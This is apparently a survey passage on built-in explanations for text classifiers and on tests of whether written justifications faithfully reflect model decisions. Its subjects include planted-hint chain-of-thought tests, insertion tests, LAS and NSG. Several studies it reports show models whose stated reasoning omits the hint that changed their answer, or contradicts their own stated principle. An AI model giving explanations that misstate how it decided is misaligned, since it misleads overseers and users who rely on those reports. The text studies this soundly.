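Narang and colleagues used only one model, WT5, which builds on T5, a network that performs every task by turning one text into another. To classify a review, T5 receives the word "sentiment" followed by the review, and outputs a label such as "negative". WT5 receives the same input with "explain" in front, and learns to output the label followed by the reason. For the noodle review, the output might be "negative explanation: we waited fifty minutes for a table".

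The model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the input and the tokens already written. The probability of the full output is therefore

p(y, z | x) = p(y | x) · p(z | x, y)

The justification z does not appear in the first factor, so it cannot affect the label that precedes it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists joint models separately from those that predict and then explain, but in a joint model that writes the label first, the label can likewise affect the justification but not the reverse. Justifications can influence such a model's labels only during training, when they help set the parameters that produce both outputs.

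Camburu and colleagues had earlier built a joint model with a shared encoder, a classifier and a network that wrote the justification. They trained it on a weighted sum of two losses:

L = αL_label + (1 − α)L_justification

With α at 0.6, the joint model's accuracy was 83.96 percent, almost the same as the 84.01 percent without justifications. Only 35 percent of its justifications for correct labels were themselves correct, compared with 64 percent when the separate explainer wrote its justification first. Part of that gap arose because Camburu and colleagues selected the joint model for label accuracy alone and gave its justification writer no attention mechanism. Without attention, the separate explainer reached 50 percent.

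The largest WT5, with 11 billion parameters, reached 92.3 percent accuracy on e-SNLI, a record at the time. People accepted 90 percent of its justifications and 78 percent of the human-written ones. Training on only 100 human explanations, along with all the labels, left accuracy roughly unchanged. The model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation, as Narang and colleagues acknowledge, so people's ratings measure how plausible its justifications are.

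### One candidate justification per label

Kumar and Talukdar's own classifier, NILE, writes a justification for every label before choosing one. It has three explainers, each trained only on human explanations for one label. For the swing example, the entailment explainer might write "The woman behind the child is her mother", and the neutral one "The woman may not be the child's mother". A scoring model then rates each candidate, and NILE chooses the label with the highest score.

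In the simplest version, the scorer rates each candidate justification separately using the same formula. If it ignored the justifications, all three labels would get the same score, so the justifications have to affect the label. But a scorer that also receives the sentence pair could use a justification's form only to recognise that it argues for entailment, then decide from the pair alone whether entailment is correct.

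To prevent this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples with justifications of the right form taken from other sentence pairs, and trained the scorer to rate them lower than the matching ones. When they then replaced every justification with a random one for the same label, accuracy fell from 91.3 to 35.3 percent, about the level of guessing. Without the extra training it fell only from 91.6 to 88.1 percent, so that scorer had been using the justifications mainly to identify which label each was written for. The large drop shows that the improved scorer responds to the content, but not that it evaluates the reasoning, because a random justification usually mentions the wrong people and objects, which is enough to reveal the mismatch.

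The table compares the simplest version of NILE with two other designs that Kumar and Talukdar built from similar networks. All three learned from e-SNLI, whose premises are image captions. The last column gives their accuracy, without further training, on sentence pairs from a wider range of sources.

| Design | Label depends on | Captions | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label first, justification afterwards | Sentence pair | 91.5% | 79.3% |
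| Justification first | One justification | 86.2% | 56.1% |
| NILE without the pair | Three candidates | 84.1% | 55.0% |
| NILE with the pair | Three candidates and the pair | 90.7% | 72.9% |

Giving the scorer the sentence pair recovers most of the lost accuracy on captions but leaves a gap of more than six points on other sources. The models that receive only justifications do much worse on those other sources, probably because the explainers make more mistakes on unfamiliar text and the label model doesn't have the original text to check the justifications against. NILE also needs an explainer for every label, which is practical for three fixed labels but not for CoS-E, where each question has its own options.

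### Prompting a large language model

A large language model can write a justification without any training on human examples, and the developer sets the order in the prompt. If the model answers first and explains afterwards, the justification cannot affect the label, as with WT5. The alternative is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the label:

z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | x, z)

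The label now depends on both the input and the reasoning, so the reasoning can change the label. But the model might also have given the same label whatever it wrote. The two-model classifier rules this out by hiding the input from the model that chooses the label, and NILE by scoring a separate candidate justification for each label.

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) separate two questions about whether an explanation is "faithful". The first is whether the label causally depends on the written reasoning, which is possible only if the reasoning comes first. The second is whether the text accurately describes how the model reached its label, which an explanation written afterwards could also do. They also found that models tend to be more confident in labels that follow an explanation, so a developer who sends uncertain cases to a human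 reviewer may end up sending fewer.

The order of justification and label is even harder to interpret in models trained to reason at length before replying. A prompt may require the justification before the label, but the model may have already chosen the label in its earlier reasoning. In that case, the justification did not contribute to the decision, even though it comes first in the reply.

### The price of a guaranteed role

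In 2020, the choice was mainly between separate explainers and joint models, both trained on human justifications. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith compared the two in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020), using a version of T5 with 220 million parameters. They trained a model to predict the label from human-written justifications alone (plus the answer options for CoS-E), then gave it justifications from three sources. The last column shows results for an ordinary classifier that received the input and wrote no justification.

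| Dataset | Human-written | Separate explainer | Joint model | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.7% | 89.1% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 84.8% | 53.5% | 62.0% | 69.2% |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 68.6% | 45.5% | 53.2% | 61.8% |

The separate explainer's column also gives the accuracy of the complete two-model classifier. It is less than two points below the ordinary classifier on e-SNLI but about 16 points below it on both versions of CoS-E. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute this to training. The explainer has to infer the answer implicitly without having been trained on labels. That is easier on e-SNLI, which has almost 550,000 examples and three labels, than on CoS-E, which has a few thousand questions and a different set of options for each.

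The joint model's justifications led to the right label more often, but they did not necessarily contain better reasons. The joint model chose its answer first and could reveal it in the justification. On CoS-E 1.0, its own answers were right 64.8 percent of the time, and the model that received only its justifications was right 62.0 percent of the time, so most of the second score could come from justifications that repeat the answer.

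Even human-written justifications were often insufficient alone. When Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a model on both the input and the human justification, its accuracy was higher than with the justification alone by 1.1 points on e-SNLI, 5.6 on CoS-E 1.0 and 12.2 on CoS-E 1.11. The small gain on e-SNLI fits its instructions, which asked for self-contained explanations. CoS-E's explanations often complement the question, so a model given only the explanation has to choose between answers such as "have fun" and "tasty" without seeing the question. The 12-point gain probably overstates this effect, because CoS-E 1.11 includes justifications such as "health complications" for the printer question, which would not identify the right answer even if justifications were normally sufficient.

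If the classifier writes only one justification, a developer can guarantee that the label depends on it only by withholding the input from the model that predicts the label. This lowers accuracy wherever justifications are incomplete or the explainer is weak. NILE can use the input and keep the guarantee, but it has to write a candidate justification for every label. Joint models avoided most of the loss in accuracy with half the parameters of the two-model design. Their labels were 0.1 points less accurate than the ordinary classifier's on e-SNLI, and 4.3 and 6.1 points less accurate on the two versions of CoS-E. But their justifications had no causal role in the individual prediction, so Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether the labels and justifications were at least associated.

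Selecting words involves a similar trade-off, but the guarantee is less useful for written justifications. Selected words always come from the input, while an explainer can write something false about it. A label model that receives only the justification will then predict the label as if the false statement were true.

### Whether justifications make current models more accurate

Language models no longer need human-written justifications to learn the format, and asking them for reasons sometimes improves their answers, depending on the task. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama. The table shows average accuracy when the models answered directly, reasoned first, or received six solved examples in the prompt. In the last column, the examples included explanations written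 by GPT-4o-mini, and the prompt also asked for an explanation with the answer.

| Task | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Six examples | Six explained examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 76.0% | 75.6% | 79.1% | 79.9% |
| e-SNLI | 59.3% | 59.1% | 72.4% | 70.1% |
| Spotting sarcasm | 56.6% | 75.2% | 58.7% | 80.1% |
| Logical expressions | 51.6% | 80.6% | 67.1% | 90.0% |
| Causal judgements | 58.7% | 64.8% | 61.9% | 65.0% |

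Reasoning before answering made almost no difference on the first two tasks, the kinds of problem e-SNLI and CoS-E cover. People need a written reason to understand why "mother" does not follow from "woman", but writing one did not make these models more accurate. Examples of correct answers helped much more on e-SNLI, and adding human-written explanations to them raised accuracy only from 72.4 to 72.6 percent. The gain on logical expressions may have been large because they have intermediate steps to work out.

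Reasoning before answering improves ordinary text classification only slightly. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared seven prompting strategies on ten language models and five datasets covering news topics, question types, sentiment, emotion-related posts and sarcasm. Reasoning first and sampling several lines of reasoning for a majority vote each typically added one to three points on large models. Searching through branching lines of reasoning often did no better than answering directly, and sometimes did worse, especially on small models. Moderately long reasoning worked best. Many of the strategies used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer.

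For financial sentiment, *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) found that direct answers agreed with human labels better than answers given after step-by-step reasoning. Giving the label before the reasoning also worked better than giving it after. Agreement declined as the output got longer, but the extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, since models may write more when a sentence is difficult.

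Asking a model to quote evidence from the text can help more than asking it to explain in its own words, at least with long documents. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), asking for supporting passages raised GPT-4's accuracy by 7.9 and 5.0 points on two of five datasets, and Gemini 1.5's by 6.4 and 3.2. On the other three, it made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. Whether the model gave its answer before or after the passages had no significant effect for Gemini, but it did for GPT-4 on three datasets, where answering first was mostly slightly better.

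Explanations help more clearly on problems that require calculation or several steps. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam to 38 models and found that requesting an explanation raised accuracy by 6.2 points, while the cost per correct answer rose only from 2.8 to 3.1 cents. Because 58 percent of responses included an explanation without being asked for one, and 93 percent did when asked, the experiment measures the effect of requesting an explanation rather than of giving one.

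A model that already reasons before replying may gain nothing from also explaining its answer. In *WordPolo* (2026), a word-guessing game, o4-mini solved 62 percent of puzzles normally and 48 percent when it had to explain each guess. The test used only 50 puzzles, so the difference could be due to chance.

Training on justifications can also improve a classifier. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) reports consistent gains from fine-tuning large language models on labels with explanations. Rajani and colleagues found a smaller gain in 2019, when human explanations used only in training raised accuracy on CoS-E 1.0 from 63.8 to 65.5 percent. The benefit is not guaranteed, since Wiegreffe and colleagues' joint models lost accuracy on the same dataset.

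Asking for a justification can change a classifier's accuracy even when the justification comes after the label, because the request is part of the input. To separate the effect of the request from the effect of the order, a developer can run the same labelled texts three times, asking for the label alone, the label followed by a justification, and the justification followed by the label. A difference in accuracy between the first two runs comes from the request, since the label is already written when the justification begins. A difference between the last two comes from the order.

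## Testing whether a written justification matches the decision

A written justification may describe the decision accurately even if the classifier produced the label first. The deletion tests for selected words are a poor way to check this, because a justification may rest on a fact that the text never states, which leaves nothing to delete. Researchers instead look for properties that any faithful justification should have. A justification that lacks one of these properties is probably unfaithful, but having it does not prove that the justification is faithful.

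### Noise and shared words

The weakest requirement is that the label and the justification are connected at all. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the word vectors that their joint models received. If the noise ruined only one of the two outputs, separate mechanisms were probably producing them. They counted how many labels changed and scored the justifications by how much they helped another model find the correct answer.

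On the hamburger question, the model still chose "have fun" and gave a sensible reason at a noise variance of 15. At 20 it named none of the options and wrote "a hamburger is a hamburger". Labels and justifications broke down between the same two levels across CoS-E 1.0, and they also broke down together on the other two datasets. But this test is easy to pass, because noise that makes a question unreadable would ruin the output of even two unrelated models at about the same point.

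In a second test, Wiegreffe and colleagues checked whether the label and the justification depend on the same words. They used gradients to rank the words in each text by their effect on the label, masked the top 10, 20 or 30 percent, and retrained the model on the masked texts. This worsened the justifications more than masking random words did. Masking the words with the most effect on the justification likewise lowered label accuracy.

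A justification can depend on the same words as the label and still be wrong. In the noodle review, the label and the justification could both depend on "waited" even if the justification claimed that the reviewer had enjoyed the wait. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

### Mentioning a word that changed the label

A more specific test edits the input so that the model's label changes, then checks whether the new justification mentions the edit. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a premise about a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra. For the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit", the model answered "neutral", with the justification that not all men are tall. Changing the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit" switched the label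 to "contradiction", but the new justification, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention "blue".

The test counts a justification as unfaithful if inserting words into the text changes the label but the new justification contains none of those words. Atanasova and colleagues applied it to four designs built from T5, including joint models and models with a separate explainer. For each text, they tried 16 insertions from a network trained to find words that change labels, and 16 random adjectives or adverbs. The table gives the results for the design with the most failures on each dataset. In ComVE, the model must pick which of two sentences defies common sense.

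| Dataset | Texts where an insertion changed the label | Texts where the justification also omitted it |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67% | 37% |
| CoS-E | 67% | 59% |
| ComVE | 62% | 52% |

No design was consistently the most faithful, although Camburu and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a separate explainer might be. The percentages do not estimate how often ordinary justifications are wrong, because a text counts if even one of 32 attempts produces a failure. A longer search would find more such texts.

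A justification passes if it contains the inserted word, even if it misstates what the word did. A model that copied the whole input into every justification would always pass. The test can also fail a justification unfairly, because an insertion may change the label by making the model weigh other words differently. Atanasova and colleagues assume this is rare.

Atanasova and colleagues also tried turning justifications back into inputs. One justification for a "neutral" label was "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When they gave the model "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, it answered "entailment", so the stated reason was not enough to produce the original label. On ComVE, they replaced the sensible sentence with the justification and checked whether the model's choice stayed the same. Between 23 and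 40 percent of justifications failed, depending on the design. The method has to be adapted to each dataset. On e-SNLI, they could rebuild fewer than half of the pairs, because the justification had to fit a known template and supply two full sentences. They found no way to rebuild the CoS-E questions.

Researchers have since refined the insertion test. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a GPT model to write 20 natural-sounding insertions per text. Siegel and colleagues dealt with the copying problem by also counting insertions that leave the label unchanged. Their score, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the label and whether the justification mentions it, so a model gets no credit for mentioning every insertion. If 50 of 100 insertions change the label, and the justifications mention 40 of those 50 and 10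 of the other 50, the correlation is 0.6.

### Planted hints and damaged reasoning

The insertion test applies to justifications written after the label. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues devised a similar test for chain-of-thought prompting, where the reasoning comes before the answer. They planted a bias in the prompt, for example by suggesting an answer or by making "A" the correct answer to every solved example. The reasoning fails the test if the bias changes the answer and the reasoning does not mention it.

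Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, illustrate the test with a question about 3!, the product of 1, 2 and 3. Without a hint, the model multiplies the numbers and picks 6. If the user suggests that the answer is 3, the model writes "3! = 3" and picks 3. The written reasoning does lead to the answer, but it doesn't mention the suggestion that caused the mistake.

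Parcalabescu and Frank point out that the model could not have reported the hint if it did not recognise it as an influence. Passing the test does not necessarily show that a model's explanations are faithful either. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran it on e-SNLI, GPT-2 passed every time because the hints did not change its answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that as newer models get better at resisting planted hints, they fail the test less often, even if their explanations are no more faithful.

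Lanham and colleagues instead tested whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, reworded it, replaced it with dots or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the right answer after a false step, it probably did not rely on that step. But it may have been able to answer without any reasoning, and Parcalabescu and Frank note that reasoning had improved accuracy only slightly in these experiments. A changed answer shows that the reasoning affected the decision, but not that it fully explains it.

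### Comparing the influence of each input word

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, needs no edited inputs written for the test. It is based on Shapley values, which estimate how much each input token raises or lowers the probability of an output, averaged over many combinations of the other tokens. The program divides each token's value by the sum of all the absolute values:

r_j = φ_j / Σ_i |φ_i|

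Here φ_j is the Shapley value of token j. The program calculates these shares for the label and for each token of the justification, then averages the justification's shares across its tokens. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose "waited", "nobody" and "superb" have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 for the label of the noodle review, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 for the justification. The score is 0.66. The main difference is in "superb", which counted slightly against the label but helped to produce the justification.

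In this example, a justification that correctly says the praise did not outweigh the wait has to mention the praise, so it may depend on "superb" more than the label does. It could therefore get a fairly low score despite being accurate, although Parcalabescu and Frank regard similar shares as a necessary condition for faithfulness. A high score also does not rule out a false statement about the words that influenced the label.

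A comparison of CC-SHAP with the earlier tests covered 11 open models, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. For justifications written after the label on e-SNLI, average CC-SHAP scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, so the input words' influence on the label had little in common with their influence on the justification. Models trained for conversation usually scored higher than their base versions, and model size made no clear difference. The tests often gave conflicting results for the same model. On e-SNLI, for example, a LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion parameters passed the insertion test 65 percent of the time and the planted-hint test 1 percent of the time.

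Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that all these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency. A network could use separate mechanisms for its answers and its justifications, so the justifications could agree with the answers without describing how the network reached them. They think measuring faithfulness will require a better understanding of how the network works internally. If faithfulness is a matter of degree, though, consistency is still useful evidence, particularly when a model fails a test.

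### When a justification gives the label away

Simulatability tests measure how much a justification helps an observer guess the model's label. A justification can make this very easy by leaking the label. For example, "This review is negative because the reviewer was unhappy" states the label but mentions no details from the review, such as the wait or the staff.

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) say that a justification leaks the label if an observer can guess the label from the justification alone. By this definition, about 85 percent of the human justifications in CoS-E leak, as do about 97 percent of those in e-SNLI. Leakage is therefore not a fault in itself, since a justification such as "They waited fifty minutes and nobody apologised" leaks the label because it is a good reason for it.

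Their correction divides the examples into those that leak and those that do not. Within each group, the program calculates the gain G, which is the observer's accuracy with the text and the justification minus its accuracy with the text alone. The score is the average of the two gains:

LAS = (G_leaking + G_non-leaking) / 2

Suppose 80 of 100 justifications leak. For those 80, seeing the justification raises the observer's correct guesses from 60 to 80, a gain of 25 percentage points. For the other 20, correct guesses fall from 14 to 12, a loss of 10 points. The unadjusted gain is 18 points, but LAS is only 7.5 because it weights the two groups equally despite their different sizes.

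Hase and colleagues trained a T5 model on the classifiers' outputs to serve as the observer. The table shows its accuracy when given the text and the justification, followed by LAS in percentage points.

| Source of justifications | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI LAS | CoS-E 1.0 accuracy | CoS-E 1.0 LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| Joint model, justification based on the label | 100.0% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |
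| Joint model, justification not based on the label | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |
| Separate explainer, one justification | 93.9% | 0.6 | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| Separate explainer, one justification per label | 99.8% | 6.7 | 88.5% | 10.3 |

On CoS-E, the observer was most accurate with the joint model whose justifications were based on the label, but that model's adjusted score was slightly negative. The model that writes one justification per label, as NILE does, had the best adjusted scores on both datasets.

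The equal weighting makes LAS unstable when almost every justification leaks. For e-SNLI's human justifications, 3 percent of the examples determine half the score. The last design's score of 6.7 has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so its lead over people on that dataset is weak evidence that it is better. Three of the researchers also took the observer's role on 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with the T5 model's, at 0.53, but the correlation for individual gains was only 0.29.

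A good LAS shows that a justification adds information about one label on one text. Someone disputing or debugging a decision needs to know whether the stated reason would still hold if the text changed, which LAS does not measure.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Mayne, Kang and colleagues test this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. If a model says that the long wait made a review negative, an observer should expect a different label when the wait was five minutes. The test has four steps:

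1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. An observer reads the question, the answer and a slightly different question, and predicts the model's answer to the new question.
3. The observer predicts again after also reading the explanation.
4. The model answers the new question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is called normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

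A_with and A_without are the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.30, meaning the explanations removed 30 percent of the observer's errors. A score of 0 means they did not help, and a negative score means they made the observer's predictions worse.

The questions came from seven data tables on heart disease, diabetes, the recurrence of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars. Templates turned each record into prose, such as a description of an employee's age, department, salary and commute. The model then chose between two answers, such as whether or not the employee was likely to leave. Mayne and colleagues made 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each table. For most tables, they paired real records that differed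 in at most two features, which avoids the odd sentences that random insertions can produce.

They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five other language models or members of the same families as observers. Explanations helped for every model, with average NSG ranging from 11 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 37 percent for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 scored 35 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28 percent. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen family, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models.

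The average NSG also varied by subject. It was 43 percent for diabetes and 6 percent for moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. Inconsistent answers explain only part of the remaining error. An observer who always knew the largest Qwen model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 78 percent, compared with 36 percent using its explanations.

Without explanations, the observers often predicted that an answer would change when it did not. Explanations made this mistake much less common, but any convincing argument for the original answer might have the same effect, even if it had nothing to do with how the model decided. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In all five families, the models' own explanations scored higher on NSG than the replacements, by 1.7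 to 4.3 percentage points.

They interpret this as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outsider lacks. The advantage is small but consistent, and it holds even when the other model is stronger. The replacement explanations achieved an NSG of 28 to 33 percent, about nine-tenths of the figure for the models' own explanations. Most of the gain is therefore not evidence of self-knowledge, although different models may reach the same answer for similar reasons, in which case a replacement could also be fairly accurate.

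Explanations misled all five observers in about 15 percent of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6 to 9 percent for the commercial models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on and explained that the numbers were equal, so it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, again killing the men, although following its stated principle would have meant driving straight on. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

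OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to the models in this study, so the scores are for an earlier generation. The study covers only questions with two possible answers, mostly about records with a fixed list of features. Finding a suitable neighbour for a restaurant review is harder, because someone has to decide which changes count as small. A user also cannot infer from an average gain whether a particular explanation is reliable.

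### Are such tests suitable for language models?

In their position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for explanations that language models give of their own answers, for three reasons. The same prompt can produce different answers and explanations on different runs, so a single run proves little. Small changes such as a missing comma can alter an answer, so a changed label may not reflect the meaning of an edit. Models also sometimes answer from general knowledge, even predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses one has been removed.

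These objections are strong against the insertion test, in which a justification may fail for omitting a word even though any edit would have changed the label. A developer can reduce the problem by repeating each question and comparing the insertion with edits that do not affect the meaning. The objections are weaker against Mayne and colleagues, who used real records, estimated the effect of inconsistent answers for two models and found similar results with three versions of the prompt. The third objection can even support a test, because if removing the words that an explanation gives as the reason for a label does not change the label, the explanation may be wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves acknowledge.

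They also argue that a model's explanations are unlikely to be introspective because it cannot observe the process that generates its answers. The small advantage of models' own explanations is evidence against the strongest form of this claim. This advantage appeared even in the Gemma models, which answer without first writing out any reasoning that their explanations could draw on.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to evaluate whether explanations are actionable, meaning that they help people make better decisions. A doctor might use a model's arguments for and against a diagnosis without assuming that they show how the model reached its own conclusion. For other uses, faithfulness remains essential, and they state that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Better faithfulness tests are therefore still needed, in addition to tests of actionability.

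Another way to avoid judging prose is to have the model explain its label with an edit. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues prompt a model to label a text, edit it as little as needed to reverse the label, and then label the edited version. The edit counts as faithful if the label changes. They tested ten models from the LLaMA 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and a two-label version of e-SNLI.

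Larger models reversed their own labels far more often. On film reviews, the smallest LLaMA model did so 4 percent of the time and the largest 89 percent. Across all the tests, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found no steady improvement with size in the commercial models, but the two tests may measure different abilities. A model can reverse a label by writing a convincing review of the opposite kind. One example changes "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", which would change the label of almost any competent classifier. A developer could check for this by giving the edits to other models. If their labels change just as often, the developer learns little from the edits about the model that wrote them.

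Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model list the words behind its label before editing them. Its edits matched human highlights best in 15 of 20 comparisons and stayed closest to the original text, also in 15. But they did not consistently reverse more labels, so the explanations looked better but were not reliably more faithful. A prompt that kept the first answer in the conversation reversed the most labels in 12 of the 20 comparisons.

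### Training models to explain their own decisions

Training on human-written justifications teaches a model to justify answers, so teaching it to report its own decisions requires a training signal from its own behaviour. Hase and colleagues made an early attempt at this by rewarding joint models when their justifications helped an observer predict their answers, and penalising leakage. In one case on CoS-E, the share of leaking justifications fell from 86 to 75 percent. In the more stable version of this training, only one of the four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

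Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka tried a simpler signal in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (December 2025). They masked each word of a text in turn to find the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its own label, which might be "hate" in "I hate waking up early". They then trained models to explain their labels in one of three ways: naming the word, blanking it out in the text, or replacing it so that the label would change. An explanation counted as faithful if making the corresponding edit changed the label.

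The models had 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the tasks were tweet sentiment, news topics and inference between sentences. Faithfulness improved in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. For tweets, the larger model's score rose from 14 to 26 percent when it named a word and from 30 to 60 percent when it replaced one. Scores for naming a word are limited because removing a single word often cannot change the label. Removing even the words that Doi and colleagues had selected for training the larger model changed the label only 30 percent of the time.

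Training a model in one style of explanation often improved the others. A model trained to name influential words also became better at blanking them out or replacing them, although a few of these results come from fewer than 50 examples. Improvements carried over to new tasks mainly when the model named words. After training on tweets, the larger model's score for naming words rose by 7 points on inference and 4 points on news topics. Since none of the three styles is free prose, the results do not show that the models would write more faithful justifications.

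The training sometimes lowered accuracy, which the main results do not show. Doi and colleagues report no significant loss, but according to their own figures, the larger model's accuracy on news topics fell from 82 to 60 percent after it learned to name words. The drop also makes the faithfulness scores harder to interpret. If a model's predictions become less certain, removing any word may be more likely to change them.

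In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to write explanations in prose. They inserted either a word or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" into the input. The model earned a reward if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or left out one that had not. For example, the model might read that Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report and answer that Jordan wants to be helpful. If adding "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", the explanation should mention the secrecy. Half of the training examples contained an insertion that had changed the answer, so the model could not do well by always mentioning the insertion or never mentioning it.

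The two models, with 8 billion parameters each, started with Phi-CCT scores near zero. After training, they scored 0.54 and 0.40 for inserted words, and 0.66 and 0.61 for hints. Scores also improved, up to 0.69, on two datasets that the models had not trained on. Training with inserted words helped much less with hints. It brought the Llama model's score on hints to 0.18, and the Qwen model showed no similar effect. Training on hints did not help with inserted words.

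Cheah and colleagues had first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They learned to do this fairly well, with correlations of about 0.54 and 0.55 for inserted words, but the models still did not mention the influence when explaining an answer. Identifying an influence when asked and reporting it unprompted therefore seem to require separate training.

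The reinforcement learning may have inflated the scores because, during training, Cheah and colleagues did not update their record of which insertions had changed the original model's answers. The trained model may decide differently, so some of the improvement could come from its answers shifting to fit the old record. They did not measure this shift. The explanations also became shorter, which makes them less likely to mention something irrelevant but gives the reader less to examine.

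Neither study measured whether training made explanations more useful for predicting answers to new questions. That would be a better check than inserting more words or making more single-word edits, because the models had already learned to do well on those tests.

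## Does explaining single predictions show how the model behaves overall?

A good explanation of one label can help an observer predict the labels of similar texts, as it did in Mayne and colleagues' tests. But someone deciding whether to use a classifier needs to know how it treats all kinds of text, and Ludan and colleagues argue that none of the three kinds of built-in explanation shows this.

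### The argument and its source

Their argument takes only a few sentences. Written out in steps, it is:

1. Selected words, similar training examples and written justifications each give a reason for one prediction.
2. A reason for one prediction does not state the principles that govern the model's other predictions.
3. To understand the model's overall behaviour, a person needs those principles.
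4. Therefore, none of the three kinds explains the model's overall behaviour.

The conclusion also follows only if collecting many such reasons would not reveal the principles either, a premise Ludan and colleagues do not state. In their introduction, they describe these explanations as "oftentimes" only local, but they omit that qualification in their review of earlier work.

They cite *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), which reports interviews with about fifty people at some thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods, and about thirty described how their organisations used them. The study supports the distinction between local and global explanations, which it defines much as Ludan and colleagues do. It does not test whether local explanations fail to convey general principles, because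 it deliberately concentrated on local methods and none of the interviewees had deployed a global one for comparison.

The deployments Bhatt and colleagues tabulate differ from the classifiers Ludan and colleagues discuss. Six score the importance of input features, one finds changes that would reverse a decision, and one measures how far an input must change to fool the model. None selects words for a separate predictor or writes a justification. Bhatt and colleagues also count prototypical examples among the global methods, which conflicts with the first premise.

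*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) similarly claims that rationales explain single instances but not how a model predicts a whole class. A restaurant owner might want to know every type of complaint that leads to the label "unfavourable" and which types matter most, but the rationale "waited fifty minutes" gives only one type. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) extends the claim to written explanations, and Gurrapu and colleagues call both rationales and written explanations local because each prediction gets its own explanation. All of these works assert the point without an experiment. It follows almost directly from the definition of "local", so their agreement adds little evidence.

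### What each kind reveals about other texts

If the classifier guarantees that dropped words cannot reach the predictor, the rationale for the noodle review shows that the predictor did not use the praise for the food. It does not show whether the selector would drop similar praise from the next review, or whether it would pick "fifty minutes" from a remark about the length of a concert. The guarantee holds for every text, but it does not determine which words the selector will drop. Zheng and colleagues' guessing game is some evidence that people cannot work this out from a few examples.

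A written justification, by contrast, can contain a general principle. "Diners who wait nearly an hour without an apology leave unhappy" applies to many reviews, so the second premise is too strong as a claim about what justifications can contain. But nothing in the classifier's design makes its next label follow the principle. For instance, GPT-5.2's answer to one of Mayne and colleagues' driving dilemmas contradicted its own stated rule.

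Explanations improved observers' predictions in that study, so models behave consistently with their explanations to some extent. However, most of the paired questions differed in only one or two features. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) defines a local method as one that explains a single instance or a group of nearby ones. By that definition, an explanation that helps observers predict a model's answers to similar questions can still be local.

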